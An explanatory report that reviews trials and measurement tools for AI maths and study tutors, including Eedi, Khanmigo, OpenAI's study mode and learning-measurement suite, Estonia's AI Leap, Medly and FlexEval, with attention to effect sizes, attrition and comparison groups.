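Like other standardised tests, Star Maths covers far more than a pupil discusses with a tutor. If tutoring raised a pupil's success on the topics it covers by 14 points, as on the follow-up questions, and those topics made up 5% of the test, the whole-test score would rise by 0.05 × 14 = 0.7 points. If the standard deviation were 16 points, the effect would be about 0.04 SD, even if the pupil forgot nothing.

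The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect of that size. Brazão calculated a 58.6% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD between the two AI groups, assuming that the first test explained half of the variation in the second. If the 916 pupils were spread across the groups as planned, the trial could reliably detect a difference between one AI group and the standard material only if it was about 0.19 SD or more. The result therefore rules out a large benefit over the standard material, but not a modest one.

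Other possible explanations are less encouraging. Pupils may have learned the material but forgotten it by the end of term. They may also have learned to answer one kind of question without understanding the idea behind it. The conversations took time that pupils could have spent on more practice, so gains on the topics discussed may have meant smaller gains on others. A test of the same misconceptions a few weeks later would help distinguish forgetting from a mismatch with Star Maths, because forgetting would lower the scores and a mismatch would not. The registration lists two eight-question quizzes during the term on topics from the previous four weeks. These should be better evidence of learning than either the immediate questions or Star Maths.

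The trial provides little evidence that a tutor needs a pupil's full history. All three tutored groups scored within two points of each other on the follow-up questions, so the extra information had at most a small effect on those scores.

### Does the AI add anything to practice?

*StudentBench* had no group that only practised, but *One Click Away* (2026) is relevant to this question. It reports a two-year experiment with Khanmigo in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Students in the treatment group used Khan Academy with Khanmigo, which was set up to coach rather than give answers, during their existing daily remedial maths sessions. Their maths scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, and by an estimated 0.14 SD for students who took part actively for the full year.

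These gains resemble those from Khan Academy practice, so the AI tutor may have contributed little. Barshay (2026), in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, describes the study for the education news site The Hechinger Report and concludes that access to Khanmigo did not improve maths performance beyond practice alone. A school that compared Khanmigo only with ordinary lessons could mistake the effect of the exercises for an effect of the chatbot.

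The Tennessee effect is also less than half the size of the smallest effect the Eedi trial could reliably detect, so the two trials don't conflict even though only one found a gain in maths achievement.

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026) compared more than 6,000 middle-school students in Hamilton County Schools who used a practice platform called NUMI, some with AI support and some without it. Students with AI worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but they got more of the attempted questions right. Because the AI would look better or worse depending on which of these measures was used, the researchers tested students a week later on both practised and unpractised material. *StudentBench* would need a group like NUMI's software-only students before a school could use its scores to judge what a chatbot adds to a good set of exercises.

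### A promising correlation and a disappointing experiment

In October 2026 Jing Liu, who directs a centre for educational data science at the University of Maryland, released two studies of AI in education with opposite results. Barshay (2026) writes in *Same researcher, opposite results* that Liu wanted them to appear together to show that AI in education is neither all good nor all bad.

One encouraging study followed 6,000 middle-school students in Deer Valley, Arizona, whose schools introduced a maths practice site called Goblins in the 2025–26 school year. Its AI tutor helped students step by step through text, voice and a virtual whiteboard. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on the state's year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. Accelerate, the non-profit that commissioned the study, equates this to three extra months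 of learning.

Nobody assigned students to use Goblins more or less. Keen students, who would have done better anyway, may have practised more, and teachers also chose which students to give problems to. The finding on use is more reliable. Half of the students reached two problems a week, which is unusual for education software, where a common rule of thumb is that about 5% of students use a product as recommended. Only 6% reached half an hour a week, which is a more usual measure.

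The University of Maryland had developed an AI assistant and was considering giving it to all 40,000 students, but its provost asked for a test first. In the autumn of 2025, Liu randomly chose 15 of 30 professors to add the assistant to their classes, while the other 15 taught the same courses without it. Students with the assistant were less engaged and got lower grades.

The Maryland result is stronger evidence of cause because the study used random assignment. But it compares only 15 professors with 15 others, so one or two unusual classes could shift the average considerably. We also can't conclude from the two studies that AI helps younger students and harms older ones, because the tools, subjects and methods differed too. If Goblins had been tested the same way as the Maryland assistant, its 0.11 SD effect might have shrunk or disappeared. Accelerate hopes to commission a randomised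 trial to find out.

### Two comparisons from Cambridge

Two studies connected with Cambridge in late 2026 concerned AI and human maths tutors. Cambridge University Press & Assessment, the university's publishing and exams organisation, announced its study on 1 December. According to its *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts*, teaching maths with AI is fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. Tes' *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (2026) adds that one AI tool struggled to give students high-quality feedback.

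An evaluator can judge the speed, accuracy and feedback quality of a tutor's output without measuring what students remember, and a tutor that gives poor feedback might still teach well through practice. The announcement's summary gives the direction of the difference in effectiveness but not its size, so the difference can't be compared with the 0.58-point gap in *StudentBench*. One tool's weakness in feedback is also little evidence about other tools.

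The second study, *Human tutoring, generative AI tutoring and independent internet search* (2026) by Ennion and McLellan of the University of Cambridge, is a randomised experiment at one English sixth-form college, where students are 16 to 18. Students worked on hard maths questions in two 20-minute rounds. Some had a human tutor, some had Khan Academy's AI tutor, and some had a search engine with its AI features turned off. Both kinds of tutor gave hints and withheld answers.

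*AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper China Science Daily (中国科学报), gives the main results from 149 students' answers and 154 questionnaires. Students with a human tutor solved the most problems and reported the largest fall in difficulty between the two rounds. Students with the AI tutor reported making more effort in the second round than those with a human tutor. Afterwards, 19.2% of the AI group felt stressed, against 5.8% with a human tutor and 32% with a search engine. In groups of about 50, that is ten, three and sixteen students, so the AI and human tutor groups differed by about seven.

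None of these results measures learning gain, because students solved the problems while they had help. The study instead targeted effort, perseverance, resilience and willingness to take on challenges, according to the University of Cambridge's *How can we … examine the impact of interactions with LLM chatbot tutors* (2025), a researcher's account of the project. The three groups did not differ significantly in willingness to take on challenges. Greater effort with the AI tutor could mean that it kept students engaged, or that its hints left them with more to do. Downes, who comments on the paper on his education blog, similarly wonders whether human tutors motivate students better or the AI simply offers a different kind of support.

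### From 868 papers to 32

Walker and colleagues searched the 868 papers that their repository gained between October 2025 and June 2026 for strong studies. Of these papers, 201 were randomised trials or quasi-experiments, which compare groups formed without random assignment. A language model screened the papers for strong evidence of cause and effect, and 97 went on to Stanford researchers. Thirty-two met the standard, or about one in 27 of the 868. Together with the 20 from the March review, they make a total of 52.

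Most of the excluded papers were never meant to measure an effect, so the small number that remained does not reflect the quality of the field. The 104 experiments excluded before a person read them are more of a concern, and Walker and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have rejected some good ones. The repository also draws mainly on preprints, so it may miss studies that appeared only in journals.

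Of the 52 papers, 42 examine tools that students use. Most of the newly added studies took place in universities and colleges, and many concern science or computing. Only five new studies of student tools came from American schools, up from none in the previous review. Tools designed to support learning produced immediate gains in some of the new studies and no benefit over static materials or ordinary practice software in others. Walker and colleagues suggest that a tool's features and the way a school introduces it may matter more than whether it is a tutor or a general chatbot, but they can't yet say which features matter.

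None of the 52 studies in the review shows whether a gain from an AI tool lasts longer than a week. Two American studies, including the one at Middlebury, found that gains were still there three days to a week later, and another, in American schools, found no significant overall improvement on a delayed test. *StudentBench* and the second Eedi trial came too late for the review, but they don't answer the question either, because *StudentBench* tested people immediately and the Eedi trial found no gain on its end-of-term test.

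Large trials planned by Eedi and by the Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that funds and evaluates experiments in English schools, are due in 2027. After its 2025 trial, Eedi also announced an American one with the curriculum company Imagine Learning, originally planned for 2026. Schools in England may have to decide whether to use the technology before the results are available, since Tes reports that the government already plans to provide AI tutors for disadvantaged students.

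## Can learning be measured during everyday use?

A trial usually ends after weeks or months, and its organisers decide who uses the tutor and for how long. *StudentBench* paid adults to spend one hour with a tutor. A company could use the records its chatbot produces every day to follow the same students for a year or more, as they do the work their teachers set and take as much help as they choose. But these records only cover what students did with help available, and measuring learning requires knowing what they can do later without it.

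The Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, which OpenAI built with the University of Tartu in Estonia and Stanford's SCALE initiative, is an ambitious attempt to get around this problem. According to OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (March 2026), the suite grew out of a trial of study mode, the version of ChatGPT that scored below GPT-5 on TutorBench.

### The study mode trial

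Study mode is ChatGPT with extra instructions to scaffold, check understanding and guide practice. OpenAI wrote these instructions with teachers and specialists in pedagogy, and tested study mode on more than 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. Students first took quizzes and answered questions about their earlier courses, study habits and experience with AI, so that the analysis could adjust for differences between them. One group then studied with ordinary online resources such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI summaries switched off. The other two groups each had access to a slightly different version of study mode. Sessions were supposed to last 40 minutes, but some students used study mode much more than others.

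OpenAI reported intention-to-treat effects, which compare everyone who was offered the tool with everyone who was not, whether or not they used it. Leaving out the students who ignored study mode would undo the benefit of random assignment, because those students may have been less motivated or more confident. If the offer makes no difference to students who don't take it up, then

effect of the offer = share who use the tool because of the offer × average effect on those students

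For example, if 60% of students use a tutor and gain 10 points from it, the effect of offering it is 6 points.

In microeconomics, students with access to study mode scored about 15% higher than the group without AI. In neuroscience they did slightly better, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. OpenAI says that technical problems and trouble getting started reduced the time some students spent studying. The neuroscience result is no evidence that study mode works in that subject, but it doesn't show that study mode is useless there either, because those problems would shrink an intention-to-treat effect.

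The 15% is relative to the comparison group's score, so it would mean 9 points if that group averaged 60 and 6 points if it averaged 40. Without the spread of scores, we can't convert it into an effect size or compare it with other trials. OpenAI also described the results as early, with analysis still under way.

OpenAI concludes that a teaching-focused style of conversation can improve learning. The trial is weak evidence for this because no group used ordinary ChatGPT, so the gain in microeconomics may have come from having any chatbot at all, as the gain at Middlebury did. The Turkish trial did test a plain chatbot as well as a tutor.

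OpenAI says the trial's exam, taken soon after studying, can't show whether gains last or whether they come with a loss of persistence or motivation. It presents the suite as the remedy. *OpenAI says AI is good for learning*, a Durham University blog post, expresses suspicion of a company that gets mixed results and then invents its own measure. The suspicion is reasonable, but independent researchers have the same complaint about short trials, and OpenAI did not invent every part of the suite.

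### The five parts of the suite

Suppose a sixteen-year-old is working out the original price of a jacket that costs €80 after a 20% discount. The student adds 20% to €80 and answers €96. The correct answer is €100.

The first part of the suite is the system instructions, which set how the model teaches. For example, they might tell it to ask what 20% off €96 is, so that the student gets €76.80 and notices the mistake. The instructions don't measure anything, but OpenAI changes them when the other parts show a problem.

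Classifiers then search de-identified conversations for "learning moments" and label features such as engagement and the correction of errors. They should pick out the jacket problem but not a request for a pasta recipe. If learning moments are rare, even a fairly accurate classifier can flag many conversations wrongly. Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 conversations contain a learning moment, and the classifier finds 80% of them but also flags 5% of the rest. It will flag 8,000 conversations correctly and 4,500 wrongly, so 36% of the flagged conversations will contain no learning moment. OpenAI's announcement gives no accuracy figures for the classifiers or the graders.

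Learning quality graders then score each moment on whether the student achieved the goal and whether the conversation followed good teaching principles. These graders are probably language models, and if so, they may have the same fault Hardy and Kim found in LLM judges, whose ratings of lessons did not track learning gains. It is also hard to tell from a chat whether the student achieved the goal. A student who types "oh, 100" after two hints may have understood that the discount applies to the original price, or just tried the next round number.

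The longitudinal graders track one learner's conversations over months for changes in engagement, persistence and metacognitive strategies such as planning and checking one's work. These graders are the most at risk of scoring only how a student talks. If the tutor asks "What's your plan?" every day, most students will learn to type a plan, and their metacognition score will rise even if they never plan when working alone. Persistence is just as ambiguous, since twenty-five messages about the jacket could come from a determined student or a confused one, and a student who leaves after two may have given up or understood.

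OpenAI also wants to track recall, or how accurately a learner remembers content from earlier conversations. This is a better measure because there is a correct answer to compare with, but only if the learner can't scroll back to find it.

The fifth part consists of tests of critical thinking, creativity and memory that other organisations designed and validated. Students take these tests in ChatGPT before, during and after the period of use. Outside tests are harder for OpenAI to bias in its favour, but a student who takes one in a chat window may have another chatbot open, which is probably what inflated the unsupervised ALEKS scores. Students may also improve just by taking similar tests several times. A term of maths tutoring would probably not change a creativity score much, however good the tutor.

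For knowledge of the curriculum itself, the suite can include exam scores, classroom observations and attendance, but only where partners provide them. Exam scores are also what OpenAI would need to validate the graders. Researchers could fit

later exam = a + b × earlier exam + c × grader's score

to students who sat supervised exams. If c were close to zero, the grader's score would add nothing to what the earlier exam already showed, and a dashboard of rising scores would tell a school very little about learning.

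### Why usage logs need a comparison group

A rising line on a dashboard includes what students learned in ordinary lessons. Comparing heavy users with light users doesn't solve this problem. Park's *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of a report by OpenAI, cites an article by Andreas Schleicher of the OECD, which runs the international PISA tests. Students who said they used AI chatbots for schoolwork scored about 20 points lower in science, on average, than those who did not. Schleicher warns that this doesn't show that chatbots caused the gap, since weaker students may ask for more help. The Deer Valley comparison of Goblins users has the same weakness.

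A company can avoid this by randomly assigning some of its users or potential users. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) did so with Medly, an AI tutoring platform, for students taking GCSE science, the exams that pupils in England sit at about 16. Some students revised with Medly and others revised as usual. After adjustment, the Medly group averaged 13.95 marks on the test that followed and the others averaged 11.39, a difference of 2.56 marks, or 0.33 SD (interval 0.18 to 0.48).

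The study's weak point is that only 644 of the 929 students who took the first test took the second. The comparison group lost 33.2% of its students and the Medly group lost 27.7%. If the roughly 25 extra students who stayed in the Medly group were its highest scorers, and scores follow a bell curve, removing them would lower the group's average by about 1.2 marks and leave a gain of roughly 1.4. The difference in dropout could therefore explain about half of the effect but is unlikely to explain all of it. Physics lost 38% of its students, so its result is less secure than those for chemistry and biology, which lost 21% and 23%.

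### The study in Estonia

OpenAI is testing the suite in Estonia through AI Leap, a national programme that began in 2025. Apolitical's *AI Leap*, a case study on a site for public servants, describes the programme's learning app, which OpenAI and researchers at Tartu built on ChatGPT. If a student asks for an essay on Greek gods, the app first asks what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time. The programme continuously tests the app against 19 criteria from Estonian educational psychologists, such as whether it prompts students to catch their own mistakes, and adjusts it when it falls short. This benefits students, but any measured effect is an average over several versions of the app.

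AI Leap's pilot year covers all 154 of Estonia's upper secondary schools, with about 20,000 students in grades 10 and 11. Tartu, Stanford and OpenAI are running a randomised trial that combines chat logs with standardised tests and tracks motivation, persistence and study habits. According to GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*, AI Leap chose upper secondary schools because their flexible curriculum makes it easier to test and change the programme. The results may not apply to younger children or more rigid school systems.

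Neither OpenAI nor Apolitical specifies what the trial assigns at random. This matters because the app became available to all students in late January 2026, so there is no obvious comparison group without it. The researchers could still randomise the version of the app, or which classes get extra encouragement to use it. A trial of two versions would show which teaches better, but not whether either is better than no app.

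Low use makes the trial even harder. By March, 7,700 students had activated accounts and just under half of those used the app each week, about 19% of the programme's 20,000 students. If the app raised weekly users' scores by 0.20 SD and did nothing for anyone else, the average effect of offering it would be about 0.04 SD. By the sample-size formula for education trials, detecting that effect takes about 9,800 students in each of two groups, which together is nearly every student in the programme. If weekly use doubled, about 2,450 per group would be enough.

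The logs also don't record what students do elsewhere. Before AI Leap, surveys put the share of Estonian students who used commercial tools such as ChatGPT for schoolwork between 64% and 90%. A student could answer the app's questions in class and have ordinary ChatGPT write the homework at night, and the app would record only the classwork. Access also varies. For *Tehisaru* (2026), an article in the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht, a participant in AI Leap's student programme interviewed 22 students and 11 teachers at five schools. The biggest surprise was the gap between schools, as people at some schools did not know how to create an account.

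No learning results have come out so far. Apolitical expects findings during 2026, but the OpenAI report that Park summarises, published in November, still has none. In the report's survey, 182 students gave the app 3.07 out of 5. Its net promoter score was −27.5, meaning students unlikely to recommend it outnumbered enthusiasts by 27.5 percentage points. About 900 students had tried the app in late 2025 and liked being asked questions instead of getting answers.

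The low ratings may come from a clumsy app, or from the effort it requires. Jaan Aru, who leads the Tartu research, thinks ordinary chatbots are too pleasant to teach well. "You learn only when it's a bit hard," Aru says in a column reprinted by Jewish World Review. Aru's team reads anonymised transcripts to see how often the chatbot gives answers and asks the student for a first step, then advises OpenAI on changes. These changes can make the app behave more like a tutor, but only the standardised tests can show whether students learn more from it.

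### Who controls the evidence

OpenAI supplies the model, stores the conversations, helped design the graders and delivers the outside tests through its own product. It also plans to use the results to improve its models, which would make the graders' scores less trustworthy as a measure of teaching. Tartu and Stanford add independent expertise, but Tartu also helped build the app it is evaluating. A critic would want the raw conversations and exam results to be available to people who built neither the app nor the graders.

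OpenAI has answered some of this. It promises to publish findings from Estonia and release the suite to schools and universities, and it says that each education system should judge AI by its own standards. Susanna Loeb, who directs SCALE at Stanford, says the work should show how AI can support rigorous learning as well as creativity and confidence. Aru hopes that other countries will reuse the methods. According to Park, OpenAI also says in its November report that account activations, usage and satisfaction are not evidence of learning, and advises governments to require independent evaluations that a supplier can't refuse.

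The company has not always kept to that standard. In March it said it would validate the suite before making it broadly available. By May, OpenAI (2026) was describing the suite as part of its school and university partnerships in a first group that includes Greece, Kazakhstan and Jordan. The "concrete signals of positive impact" in that update include counts of use, such as a million Jordanian students who had used an AI assistant and 1.5 million prompts from teachers in Kazakhstan. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) reports that access to ChatGPT improved the quality of students' work in an experiment with more than 1,000 participants, run by researchers at Bocconi University. This is better evidence than a count of prompts, but it concerns work done with the tool. OpenAI's newsletter *A consequential moment for AI and education* is more cautious, calling findings on AI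 and learning "early and mixed". A reader's comment below it proposes taking the tool away and asking students to explain the idea, answer a counterexample or solve an unfamiliar problem.

Following a learner over time also makes privacy harder to protect. OpenAI says it removes identifying details, but the longitudinal graders need some code that links a student's chats from one month to the next. Someone must also be able to match that code to a real student to compare the chats with exam results. Estonia changed its law in December 2025 to allow schools to use AI apps in lessons, and AI Leap does not allow OpenAI to train its models on students' conversations. A risk assessment that AI Leap commissioned from Tartu's Centre for Ethics still lists data breaches among twelve risks, along with schools' limited means to protect students' rights. The assessment's first recommendation is to judge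 the app by whether it serves the goals of Estonian education, such as deep learning and the student's wider development.

### Tests that a school or ministry can run

An open tool would let a school or ministry examine a product without relying on the supplier's graders. One such tool, FlexEval, can score complete conversations from a product in use, although Christie and colleagues built it mainly for developers. Some of its measures are short programs that calculate, for example, the length of a reply or the difficulty of its wording. Others use a language model, which can run on the school's own computers, to apply a written rubric.

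In the first of two demonstrations, Christie and colleagues had five models continue the openings of conversations in which people had provoked chatbots into harmful replies. GPT-4 graded each model from A to F on how far it went along with harmful statements. TinyLlama, the smallest, mostly got Fs, while A was the most common grade for the other four.

In the second demonstration, three models labelled what teachers said in the NCTE lesson transcripts as on or off task. Their F1 scores against human labels ranged from about 0.65 to 0.85. The models are from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better. Still, deciding whether a teacher is talking about the lesson is much easier than deciding whether a student has learned from it. Christie and colleagues advise validating any rubric before relying on a model to apply it. FlexEval requires some programming, so few schools could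 use it without help. Like OpenAI's graders, it has no comparison group unless someone supplies one.

Official rules could require suppliers to provide better evidence, but Greece's rules focus on other matters. In May 2026 two Greek ministries set conditions for using AI in secondary schools. According to Park's list, which draws on OpenAI's report, these include voluntary participation by schools, supervision by trained teachers, a privacy assessment before adoption, procedures for harmful content and a coordinator in each school. They also forbid fully automated grading decisions and the profiling of students. None of these conditions requires a supplier to show that students learn. The ban on profiling could even prevent a school from using graders that track one student's motivation and persistence, depending on how the courts define profiling. A ministry could require evidence of learning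 without any profiling. It could have suppliers give access to randomly chosen classes first, then compare average results on an exam that all the classes already sit.
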